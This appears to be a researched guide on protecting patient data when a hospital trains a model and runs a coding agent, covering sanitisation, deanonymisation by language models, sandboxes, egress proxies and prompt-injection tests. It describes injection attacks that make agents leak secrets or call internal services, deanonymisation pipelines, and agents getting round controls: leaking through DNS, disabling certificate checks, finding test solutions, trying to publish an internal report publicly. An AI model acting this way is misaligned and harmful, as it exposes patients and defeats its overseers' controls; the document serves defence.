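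Furukawa and Oprea also tested Microsoft's Presidio for scrubbing such training sets. In the medical data it masked nearly all names and email addresses and 99% of phone numbers, but only 62% of locations. Locations are also among the details their attack recovers best. Given only a name, an improved version of the attack found the right city within 50 guesses for 16% of people in the medical data and 36% in the legal data, though some of these matches were lucky guesses.

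For dates and times, Presidio instead marked too much. It found all of them, but only 13% of what it marked was a date or time that needed masking. The rest included postcodes and quantities of medication. A hospital that trained a model on such text would teach it to write discharge letters with blanks where the doses should be. Masking would also make the model worse at tasks that need personal data. If every example of an email to a doctor has a marker in place of the birth date, the model will probably learn to write the marker, even when a patient has supplied the date.

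Realistic replacements avoid much of this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and five agencies from the United States, Britain and New Zealand recommend masking data with invented values that look real and keep the same overall distribution. A real name that the software missed is then also harder to spot among hundreds of invented ones. The agencies also advise organisations to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. If the hospital trained a model on raw letters, the model's answers would need the same protection as the letters.

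Results from tests on invented people may not carry over to real records. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) used an invented financial dataset and two private sets of German health records from a university hospital in Munich. On the invented data, fine-tuning made every kind of personal data easier to extract. On the real records, dates and postcodes sometimes became harder to extract after fine-tuning, while names remained at risk. The original model may have produced many of the dates and postcodes by chance, because they follow common patterns.

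### Finding the person in what remains

The Netflix attack needed two tables of film ratings. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, showed that language models can make similar matches from ordinary prose. Their method has four steps:

1. A model reads everything a person has posted under a pseudonym and lists facts that could identify them, such as their job, city and interests.
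2. The system turns the list into an embedding and finds the candidates whose embeddings are closest.
3. A model picks the most likely candidate, and a stronger one compares the two profiles in detail.
4. The stronger model states how confident it is, and the attacker discards matches below a chosen level.

They tested this on 987 people who had linked their accounts on the career site LinkedIn and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then checked whether the system could find each person's Hacker News account among about 89,000. With the confidence level set so that 99% of matches were right, it found 45.1% of the accounts. Embeddings alone found 4.4%, and a version of the Netflix method found 0.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a model reason about the candidates.

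In a simpler attack, Lermen and colleagues gave an agent with web search a summary of each Hacker News user's posts and asked it who the person was. It named 226 of 338 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and cost one to four dollars per user. A skilled investigator could have found the same people, but might have needed hours for each.

People who link their forum account to their CV aren't trying to hide, so these rates are probably too high for people who are. Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on interviews with 125 scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. Among the 33 scientists who described their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, though nobody could fully verify the matches. People are much easier to identify when they reveal more, and a discharge letter reveals many facts at once. When the researchers matched Reddit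 users by the films they discussed, they found 3% of those with one film in common between the two sets of posts and 48% of those with ten or more, with 90% of the matches correct.

Wen and Li (2026) tested in *AgentDoxx* whether sanitising stops such agents. They invented 822 interviews about using AI at work, each built from public facts about a real person, and removed the names. The five best of 15 model setups each identified 47 to 48% of the people. Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download, so an attacker doesn't depend on a company that might refuse. With web search switched off, three open-weight models still identified 15 to 28% of the people using only what they had learned in training.

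Masking names, places and organisations gave little protection. Of a sample of interviews that attackers had identified before masking, 85.3% were still identified by at least one attacker afterwards. Plausible false details worked better and halved the attackers' average accuracy, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Telling the model to respect privacy cut accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search. This instruction also doesn't protect text that has left the hospital, because attackers write their own agents' instructions.

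The 85.3% should not alarm the hospital too much, because the people in this test had introduced themselves on Reddit with links to their own web pages, and most patients have a much smaller public presence. When Wen and Li attacked 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published, they could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. But at the same rate, the hospital's letters would expose about 480 patients. Patients whose illness or accident was in the local newspaper would be at greatest risk.

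Identifying details differ from one text to the next, so a sanitiser could use an attack to find them. The system in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) runs an attacking agent once to find which details identify the person, then repeatedly rewrites the text, using a language model to check whether those details can still be inferred. The hospital would have to be careful with this method, because an agent that searches the web for a rare operation in a named village sends those facts to the search company. The hospital could run the attack on invented letters first, or let the agent search only a local copy of public pages.

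### Working passwords in training text

Secrets end up in training data too. Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked secrets, searched the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use for training. In February 2025 it reported finding 11,908 different secrets that still worked, spread over 2.76 million pages, including one key that appeared about 57,000 times. Many were keys that programmers had typed directly into the code of public web pages.

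A model could well memorise a key that appears on thousands of pages. But Truffle Security searched the raw archive, which developers usually filter and deduplicate before training, so its count doesn't show how many of these keys any model has learned.

Secrets are easier to deal with than personal data in two ways. A scanner can check whether something is a real key by trying to log in with it, which removes the doubt about long random strings. On a collection of program code, Privacy Filter, which has no such check, found 96.5% of the tokens in real secrets, but a quarter of the tokens it marked were harmless. The owner can also replace a leaked key, unlike a birth date, and any copy in a model's weights then becomes useless. Before the hospital's coding agent first reads the code repository, the team should replace every credential that has ever been in it, including those in old versions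 of the scripts.

### Training without the real letters

If sanitising always misses something, a team could instead train on text about invented patients. The Privasis records show that invented documents can look convincing. Seven people judged a mix of Privasis and human-written documents without knowing which was which. They found 113 of the 128 invented documents natural and coherent, compared with 111 of the 128 human-written ones. Kim and colleagues also searched for real people who matched the invented profiles and found none.

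A medical model needs more than natural-looking records, however. Kim and colleagues chose ages and blood types at random, with every value equally likely, so the records don't reflect how common anything is among real patients. This hardly matters for privacy research, which is what they built the collection for. But a model trained on these records could learn the wrong rates of pneumonia for people aged 30 and 80. Fitting the generator to the real letters would correct the proportions but bring back some of the privacy risk.

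Training the generator with differential privacy would limit this. Google showed in September 2025 that the method can work for a whole language model. It trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, from the start with DP-SGD, which clips each example's influence and adds noise. The guarantee for each training sequence has an ε of at most 2, which corresponds to a factor of about 7.4 (e²). When Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of training passages, it found no sign that the model had memorised the rest. The private training reduced quality, and Google likened VaultGemma's abilities to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

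The guarantee applies to each 1,024-token sequence separately, so it is weaker for a fact that appears in many sequences. It also covers only Google's training text. It would still hold for that text if the hospital fine-tuned VaultGemma on its letters in the ordinary way, but it would not protect the patients. To protect them, the hospital would have to use differential privacy in its own fine-tuning as well.

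### Removing data from a finished model

A hospital that has already trained a model on raw letters may want to clean the model instead of starting again. Making a trained model forget something is called unlearning. *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (Boutet and Magnana, 2025) presents a two-step method. The first step resets a random half of the neurons in the model's last layer, which disrupts its memory of specific words but leaves the earlier layers unchanged. The second step retrains the model on the same text but never trains it to predict words on a forbidden list, though those words remain in the text as context for predicting others.

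Boutet and Magnana tested this unlearning method on small versions of BERT and GPT-2, with 110 and 124 million parameters, after fine-tuning them on 928 English discharge summaries. They report that the models repeated far fewer identifiers after a single extra pass through the data, and that the words that appeared most often in training were the most affected. The result is encouraging, but a model with 8 billion parameters can memorise much more, and some of that may be stored in its earlier layers. The method also needs a list of everything to forget, so it won't target names that the detection software missed.

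*Privacy ripple effects from adding or removing personal information in language model training* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) reports that when some people's personal data was removed and a model was trained again, the new model could memorise other people's data that the old one had not. Adding data, in one setting, increased the memorisation of other personal data about 7.5 times. A model also sometimes memorised a detail from early in its training only after it was trained on similar ones later.

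So if Maria Keller asks the hospital to delete her letters and the team retrains the model without them, another patient's details that were previously impossible to extract might become extractable, even though that patient's record hasn't changed. This is no reason to refuse the request, but the team should repeat its memorisation tests on all patients after every retraining.

### When the law counts data as anonymous

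The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. Data is anonymous if nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used, given factors such as cost, time and available technology. Pseudonymised data normally still counts as personal.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. As Boutet and Magnana summarise it, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that it will reproduce such data is insignificant, whether under deliberate attack or in response to ordinary questions. The authorities judge each model separately. The Board set no numerical threshold, but a model's owner would struggle to call the likelihood insignificant if fine-tuning raised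 the model's chance of revealing an email address within 100 guesses from 5.3% to 14.7%, as in Furukawa and Oprea's test.

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data isn't automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's former shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Under the ruling, such data is personal for a recipient if that recipient could reasonably identify the people. The comments were still personal data for the agency, which kept the key to the codes, and its duty to tell the commenters who would receive their comments applied whether or not Deloitte could identify them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a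 similar test into the GDPR.

The hospital keeps the table that links stand-ins to patients, so its pseudonymised letters remain personal data in its hands and the GDPR applies to the training. The same letters might not be personal data for the outside company that runs the coding agent's model, provided it has no realistic way to identify the patients. That was easier to argue when identifying someone from a page of prose took an investigator several hours. Lermen and colleagues did it for a few dollars. Because the test depends on cost and technology, letters that were anonymous for a recipient can stop being anonymous without any change to their text.

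## 2025 and 2026: sandboxes and outbound filters for coding agents

A sanitised letter can still identify a patient, so it matters where the hospital's coding agent could send one. Coding agents often run shell commands on a machine that holds much more than the project they are working on. *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, a September 2026 guide from the University of Cambridge, lists what the university's operations engineers usually have on such a machine, including cloud credentials, login keys and access to infrastructure that can affect live systems.

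### Why people approve everything

At first, developers controlled coding agents by approving each command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for permission before it changed a file or ran most commands, which could mean dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Most of these commands are harmless, so people get used to clicking "approve" and stop reading the requests, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

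Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read the plans. To test whether users also read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

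The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers with something to lose may be more careful, but that doesn't explain why the testers got worse during the session. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

With a sandbox, the developer decides once what commands can reach, and the agent can then work within those limits without asking for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. This figure does not measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

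### Why files and network both need limits

A sandbox that restricts only files leaves the network open. If planted text misleads the hospital's agent, the agent can still send out anything it can read, such as the login key for the training server. If the sandbox restricts only the network, the agent could alter a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox, where no network limits apply.

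According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default write only to the project folder but can read almost the whole computer. If the table that links stand-ins to patients were on the same machine, only the network filter would stop a command from sending it out. The hospital team could forbid the agent to read the table's folder, but keeping the table on a different machine is safer because a mistake in the settings then can't expose it.

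The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, which a team needs to configure as well.

### One request through a filtering proxy

Most of these systems control outbound traffic with a filtering proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the agent's behalf. Suppose the hospital's agent installs a library for reading dates, and the installer needs a file from pypi.org, the public registry for Python packages. In a strict setup, the request goes through these steps:

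1. Name lookup. A computer normally asks a name server to turn "pypi.org" into a numerical address, using the domain name system (DNS). Here the sandbox has no name server, so the installer passes the name itself to the proxy.
2. Connection request. The installer asks the proxy to open an encrypted connection to pypi.org.
3. Allowlist check. The proxy looks for the name on its list and refuses the request if the name isn't there. Matching is literal. In both OpenAI's and Docker's systems, a rule for example.com doesn't cover api.example.com.
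4. Address check. The proxy looks up the numerical address and refuses any that belongs to a private network or to the metadata service that the Capital One attacker used. It then connects to exactly the address it checked, so the name can't lead somewhere else a moment later.
5. Inspection, which is optional. Without it, the proxy passes the encrypted data along unread. With it, the proxy decrypts the request, reads it and encrypts it again.
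6. Method and path. A web request has a method, such as GET for fetching a page or POST for submitting data, and a path, the part of the address after the site's name. If the proxy can read the request, it can allow only GET, and only for package files.
7. Log entry. The proxy records the sandbox, the destination, the rule that applied and the time.

The fourth step follows *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, in which simedw describes a system that one company runs for its customers' agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes two further features of a proxy used in training a model. The proxy refuses forbidden requests immediately and gives the reason, because a program that gets no reply may wait for minutes. It also has an audit mode, which blocks nothing but logs the requests it would have refused. The hospital team could run its agent in this mode on invented letters for a week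 to find out which destinations the agent needs.

Inspection takes a lot of work. Programs in the sandbox must trust a certificate that the proxy issues, and each programming language stores its trusted certificates in a different place. If the team misses one, a tool fails, and it is tempting to fix it by switching off certificate checks. simedw notes that agents are very good at finding such fixes, and the habit can spread into the code they write. Some programs reject the proxy's certificate whatever the settings, so the team must exempt them from inspection. A proxy that decrypts everything can also read every password and letter that passes through it, so the hospital would have to guard it as carefully as the data.

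### Blocking below the agent

A developer can use a setting inside the sandbox to send programs' traffic through a proxy. Most programs follow the setting, but the agent can change it or write a program that ignores it. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, states that "proxy configuration is connectivity, not containment". The block has to be in the network, where the agent has no control. In the system simedw describes, a firewall outside the sandbox discards all traffic except what is sent to the proxy's address and port, and the setting inside is only a convenience.

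The firewall can't replace the proxy, though, because it can permit connections to the model company's API but can't distinguish between kinds of API request.

These protections can also fail without anyone noticing. In INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network*, a developer found that the firewall rules disappeared whenever the machine restarted, and added a service to reload them and a flashing warning in case that failed. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, but an administrator can make it stop instead. Every sandbox in *Arctic-SWE* tries to reach the cloud metadata service at startup, and the run ends if anything responds. The hospital could run the same test against its patient record system, which should never respond to the agent.

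### What the products do by default

The table shows how several designs treat an agent before anyone changes the settings. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

| Design | Network | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | Open during setup, then off while the agent works | An isolated container |
| Codex on the user's computer | Off | Commands can write only to the project folder and temporary folders |
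| Claude Code with its sandbox switched on | Approved domains only; the user decides about new ones | Commands can write only to the project folder but read almost everything |
| Docker Sandboxes | The user chooses open, balanced or locked down | Only the project folder is visible |
| Kubernetes architecture | The model's API, an internal gateway and name lookup | Code the agent writes runs in a separate sandbox |
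| Sandlock | Listed destinations only | Listed folders only |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that when Codex runs in the cloud, setup scripts can use the network and any secrets the customer has configured, but the system removes those secrets before the agent starts. On the user's own computer, turning on network access doesn't turn on the filter, so a developer who turns on only network access gives the agent unrestricted access.

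Developers who do want a filter in the cloud version can start from a ready-made list. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists 71 domains that programmers commonly need, including google.com, github.com and microsoft.com. The list saves time, but it covers far more of the internet than the hospital's agent needs. OpenAI also lets customers block every HTTP method except those for fetching data and requesting information about it.

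Docker, which makes widely used software for packaging programs, runs each agent in a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel. An agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine. In March 2026, Docker's *Network policies* described an experimental version that by default allowed traffic to everything except private networks. It called this "allowlist mode", though the term usually means the opposite. By August, Docker's *Local policy* offered users a choice of three presets. The balanced preset blocks traffic by default but permits common development sites and any address matching a wildcard for Microsoft's cloud storage, which many unrelated customers share. The strictest preset blocks even the model's API, so the agent can't work until someone adds it.

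Protection can also depend on the age of the account. Docker's hosted service now denies everything by default, but Docker lets older accounts keep their default of allowing everything.

Other companies have chosen different defaults for internet access. GitHub limits its Copilot cloud agent with a firewall and a recommended allowlist, both on by default. In April 2026 Cursor gave its cloud agent internet access by default and let it run all commands automatically. Cursor acknowledged that an attacker could trick the agent into uploading code.

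### Hostname rules on Kubernetes

Kubernetes is a system for running programs across many servers, and its built-in network rules identify outside destinations by numerical address. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, October 2026) argues that this doesn't suit agents, because a model company's API keeps its name while its addresses change, so a list of addresses soon becomes either wrong or far too broad. The paper proposes rules based on hostnames instead. These block all traffic by default and let the agent reach only name lookup, an internal gateway that controls its tools, and one model API. Sandboxes that run code the agent has written typically get no outside network access.

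This follows the principle that "the model is not a security boundary". OWASP similarly advises planning for the model to be manipulated.

How hard this is to set up depends on the cloud provider. Google and Microsoft offer hostname rules for their Kubernetes services, though Microsoft charges extra and Google limits each name to 50 addresses. Amazon's own network rules can't filter by hostname, so customers have to add other software or a proxy. Podala Narasimha analyses how the architecture would handle four attacks but doesn't run them, and reports no measured success rates or costs. The example policy lets the agent look up any name, which leaves open a channel discussed below.

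### Stages with and without network

Some tasks need both private data and network access. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) splits such a task into stages that have different permissions and are connected by one-way pipes.

Suppose the hospital's date script crashes on unusual dates. The first stage can open the letters but has no network access, and it outputs only a list of the date formats it finds, such as "day.month.two-digit year". The second stage receives this list and can download a library, but it can't open the letters. An attacker who takes over the second stage through a tampered library can steal only the list of formats.

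Wang and Zheng point out that Sandlock controls what each stage can reach but not what goes through the pipe between stages. An attacker who controlled the first stage could write a patient's name into the list. To prevent this, the hospital would need a simple program between the stages that rejects anything except known date formats. The developer also has to divide the task correctly, because Sandlock enforces whatever division it is given.

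Sandlock looks up each permitted hostname once, at the start, and uses only those addresses afterwards. It can limit methods and paths, but for encrypted traffic the user has to turn on inspection. It adds about 5 milliseconds to each command. Starting a Docker container took roughly 44 times as long as starting a command in Sandlock, which matters if an agent runs dozens of short commands a minute, each in a fresh sandbox. Sandlock followed its rules in ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file or connecting to an unlisted host. None of the checks involved someone trying to break out, and all stages share the computer's kernel, so Wang and Zheng recommend small virtual machines when hostile users share a server.

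### An allowlist for the hospital's agent

The hospital's agent needs to install libraries, save scripts, start training runs, read documentation and reach its model. A reasonable list has five entries.

| Entry | Limit | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Public package registry | Fetching package files only | Installing any published package, including a tampered one |
| Internal code repository | The team's own project only | Saving anything the agent has read where colleagues can see it, and changing scripts that other machines later run |
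| Training server | Starting training runs only | Running the agent's scripts on a machine that holds the pseudonymised letters |
| Documentation site for the main library | Fetching pages only | Reading text that strangers wrote, and sending some data in the addresses requested |
| The outside company's API | Requests to the model only | Sending that company anything the agent has read |

The team could remove the first and fourth risks almost entirely by keeping checked copies of the few dozen libraries it uses and a local copy of the documentation. The training server needs its own outbound filter, because otherwise a script that the agent starts there could reach the whole internet. The patient record system, search engines and public code-sharing sites are not on the list.

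The last entry is the hardest to narrow because a model company's API often does more than run the model. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), which describes a test system for coding agents, mentions web search and code execution on the providers' own servers, and file storage on a shared account. Its solution is a relay that forwards only requests to the model by default. The relay also adds the API key itself, so the agent never holds it. The hospital could use a similar relay, but it would still have to keep raw letters out of the sandbox.

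Most of the limits in the table work only if the proxy can read encrypted requests. If it can't, allowing the agent to reach the team's own project also allows it to reach every other project in the repository that its token can open.

Cambridge's guide advises keeping the list of extra domains in the same repository as the code, so that a colleague sees each new entry before it takes effect. This is better than letting entries accumulate on one engineer's laptop. But the hospital's agent can edit that repository, so the team has to make sure a person approves each change to the list before it takes effect.

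### What an allowlist can't stop

Data can leave through a permitted site, because many sites let anyone store text or files and an allowlist usually can't distinguish between a site's users. Anthropic and Docker both give github.com as an example of a domain too broad to permit without thought. Both also warn that a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic relies on the name the program supplies, and that some requests can reach a site other than the one named.

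Name lookup can send data out of the network even if no connection follows, because the lookup passes information to outside servers. The developer at INNOQ left it open and planned to tighten it later. OpenAI describes Codex's check on looked-up names as best effort and, if hostile name servers are a concern, recommends further controls at a lower level. According to *Tracekit Box* (2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through name lookup, which the sandbox's network filter didn't cover.

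A package mirror may give agents access to more than its users realise. *Avalon-M1* gave agents old programming problems to solve and let them download Go packages. The public package server also held later versions of the projects those problems came from, which could contain the solutions, so the developers had to block those projects and their copies one by one.

Agents may use such openings even when no attacker is involved. *Arctic-SWE* reports an experiment in which Cursor removed the later history from the test projects and put the agents behind a default-deny proxy. One model's score on a standard programming test fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Because Cursor made both changes at once, it is unclear how much of the drop came from restricting the network. The results suggest that the models had been finding some answers instead of working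 them out.

### Silent Egress

Few researchers have measured how well outbound filters protect agents. The July 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists only one paper under network egress control. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest figures, though on a small scale.

They built an agent on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained an instruction to send a secret from the agent's prompt to another server. They varied where on the page the instruction appeared (title, description, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through a redirect, and whether the agent was to send the secret in one request or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

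The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of them, or 88%. It did so in 99% of runs when the instruction asked for a single request, and in 77% when it asked for the data in pieces, which is a harder task for a small model. In 120 runs with harmless pages, it never contacted that server. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary that the user saw gave no sign of the leak, so a reviewer who read only the agent's answers would have missed it.

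Lan and colleagues then tried defences against the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Telling the model never to follow web content | 20 | 20 |
| Tags that mark web text as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Both of these | 17 | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0 |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
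| Filter for words such as "password" | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0 | 0 |
| All defences together | 0 | 0 |

The allowlist result is the most useful. The agent obeyed the planted instruction every time, but no data got out because the attacker's server wasn't on the list. That outcome was inevitable, but it shows the advantage of a defence that doesn't depend on the model. Instructions to the model helped somewhat but still failed in more than half of the runs. The difference between 20 and 17 is small enough to be chance.

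The other filters deserve less confidence. The filter for suspicious addresses looked for words such as "collect", which appears in the paper's own example of an attack address. The last two filters seem to have made the agent try less often, and Lan and colleagues suggest that the agent avoided random-looking text while the filter was active. That is hard to believe unless something told the model about the filter. The leak figures for secrets sent in pieces are also impossible as defined, because they show sensitive data in the first request in 26% of runs but in the first three requests in only 16%.

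Lan and colleagues say the conditions favoured the attacker, because the secret was already in the prompt and the model had minimal instructions. They expected that stronger models might be even more vulnerable, since they follow instructions better. Later tests don't support this for every model. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on newer models. With no permission checks, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, and 19% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison between the two companies is hard to interpret because the attacks had been developed against an older Claude model. Even so, a team can't assume that a good result for one model will hold for the next.

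### Default deny or automated review

Default deny makes coding agents less useful. An agent that can't search the web may use an outdated command or fail to find a known fix, and each new tool or library may require a change to the allowlist. Anthropic makes this argument in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where it calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance.

In Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and the agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The configuration for HIPAA, the US health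 privacy law, is the exception and starts with manual approval. A hospital outside the United States might not use that configuration, and would then start in auto mode unless it chose manual approval.

Automated review clearly did better than tired people. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) that Anthropic showed its testers. The testers caught only six of the 116 it allowed, so adding their checks would have raised the total to 943. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped it, as would an allowlist that didn't include that site.

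Anthropic also reports that teams and enterprises using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The teams that adopted it may have been more productive anyway, and a count of pull requests does not measure their quality.

But an 11% miss rate is high for a hospital. If the misses were independent, the chance of at least one of ten dangerous commands getting through would be about 69%. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, designed artificial attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Real sessions contain far fewer dangerous commands than these tests. Still, an allowlist, like the fixed rules against leaks through images, doesn't have to recognise each new case. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends isolated environments.

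Default deny also hinders some kinds of work more than others. The developer at INNOQ needed only 12 entries and rarely had to change them. The agents there do without web search, and the developer looks things up in a separate chatbot that has no access to the code. This would suit the hospital's agent, which mostly edits scripts for cleaning data and training a model, but it would work much less well for an agent that has to compare hundreds of new websites.

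A team can also use automated review only for exceptions. OpenAI's Auto-review judges only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as a blocked network request, and leaves actions inside the sandbox alone. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI permits expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. In Trajectory Labs' tests, 5.8% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with none against three Claude models in auto mode, though OpenAI has since released a new version.

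For the hospital, default deny is the better starting point, because the agent needs few destinations and a leaked letter can't be taken back. An automated reviewer could handle requests to fetch pages from unfamiliar sites if the sandbox contains only invented letters. Where the sandbox holds patients' data, a person should decide on each new destination. With so few destinations, these requests should be rare enough for someone to read properly.

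## 2025 and 2026: access to internal services, APIs and credentials

Blocking a system doesn't work when the agent needs it for its task. Suppose the hospital team notices that its export contains too few discharge letters from May 2024. To find out why, the coding agent has to query the patient record system, which the outbound filter has so far blocked. It may also need the ticket system, where colleagues and outside suppliers report errors. If the team wants the agent to do this work, it has to give the agent access to the systems it needs and limit what it can do there.

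### The confused deputy

A service usually decides whether to answer a request by checking who sent it. If the agent has a valid login, the service will answer, even if the request began as a line that a stranger planted in a ticket. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own access rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose where it saved its debugging output, and one of them entered the name of a file in that directory that held billing records. The compiler overwrote the records, and the operating system allowed it because it checked only whether the compiler had permission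 to write there. Server-side request forgery (SSRF), which was used in the Capital One theft, exploits the same confusion.

### A test on a concert website

In April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian measured how readily language models become confused deputies (*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*). They built a small concert-ticket website with an AI assistant, whose only tool fetched any web address the model supplied and returned the text. The same server also ran an administrative service that could list and delete users. It required no password but accepted requests only from the server itself, so the assistant could reach it and outsiders couldn't.

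In four of the attacks, the attacker used the chat to ask the assistant to check whether a port on the server was open, list the users, delete a user, or call an address that makes a change but returns an empty page. The attacker claimed, for example, to be working in an authorised maintenance mode. In the fifth attack, the attacker hid an instruction in a concert review, and the assistant read it when an ordinary visitor asked about the concert. Each model faced each attack ten times.

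The researchers also tried a stricter prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. This prompt stopped every attack typed into the chat, so the table shows those attacks only with the ordinary prompt.

| Model | Port check | List users | Delete user | Empty reply | Planted review, ordinary prompt | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
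| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Llama's result is odd because the planted review worked more often with the stricter prompt. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the extra rules amplified the attack. But they also changed the review for that test, adding a fake notice that the list of permitted addresses had been extended, so the increase may reflect a better attack. Either way, an attacker can add text that contradicts an allowlist that exists only in the prompt.

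The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are encouraging but weaker evidence than they look. All ten attempts took place in one conversation, so once a model had refused, its refusal was in its context for later attempts. Claude's refusals shrank from long explanations to almost single words. The researchers also did not try to improve their attacks against the models that resisted.

### What network rules can and can't stop

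Network rules can stop SSRF whatever the model does. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend denying outgoing requests by default and blocking private addresses, internal names, cloud metadata services and the server's own internal address. That last block has to be on the server or in the fetching tool, because a request from a server to itself never crosses the network and a firewall between machines wouldn't detect it. Preventing the model from supplying an address is safer still. For example, the model could name a concert, and ordinary code could look up the address to fetch. The administrative service should also have required a password.

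The same network rules help with some other old web flaws. XML, a common format for structured documents, lets a document name outside addresses for the receiving program to fetch, and the rules can block the fetch. If an attacker gets a tool to run an extra command, the rules won't stop the command but can stop it from sending anything out.

Other flaws operate entirely within connections that the network has to permit:

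- In SQL injection, the attacker gets the model to write a harmful database command, and the application sends it over its normal connection to the database.
- In cross-site scripting, the application displays the model's answer without checking it, and the user's browser runs code contained in the answer.
- In an insecure direct object reference, a service returns any record whose number the requester supplies, without checking whether that person may see it.

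Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public case of the last flaw. A shop's chatbot looked up any order number a visitor mentioned and gave out other customers' email addresses and shipping details. Order numbers had a fixed prefix and six digits, so an attacker could try them one after another. A hospital tool that accepts any patient number would have the same flaw.

### Controls on a single query

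The easiest way to let the hospital's agent into the record system would be to give it the team's read-only password. Many personal agents get access this way. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, a popular agent that runs on the user's own computer and needs the user's API keys and account logins. OpenClaw was released in November 2025, and by the time of their study it had accumulated more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities.

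In tests, OpenClaw and three similar agents all checked file access at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text. An attacker who takes over the part that reads messages can therefore bypass the check. Operating systems avoid this by running the check in a separate, more privileged component.

The hospital team can do better with a series of controls on the query about the missing letters.

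The agent should have its own account. If it used an engineer's account, the team couldn't tell the agent's queries from the engineer's in the record system's log, or revoke the agent's access without also revoking the engineer's. A separate account can also have fewer access rights than any person on the team.

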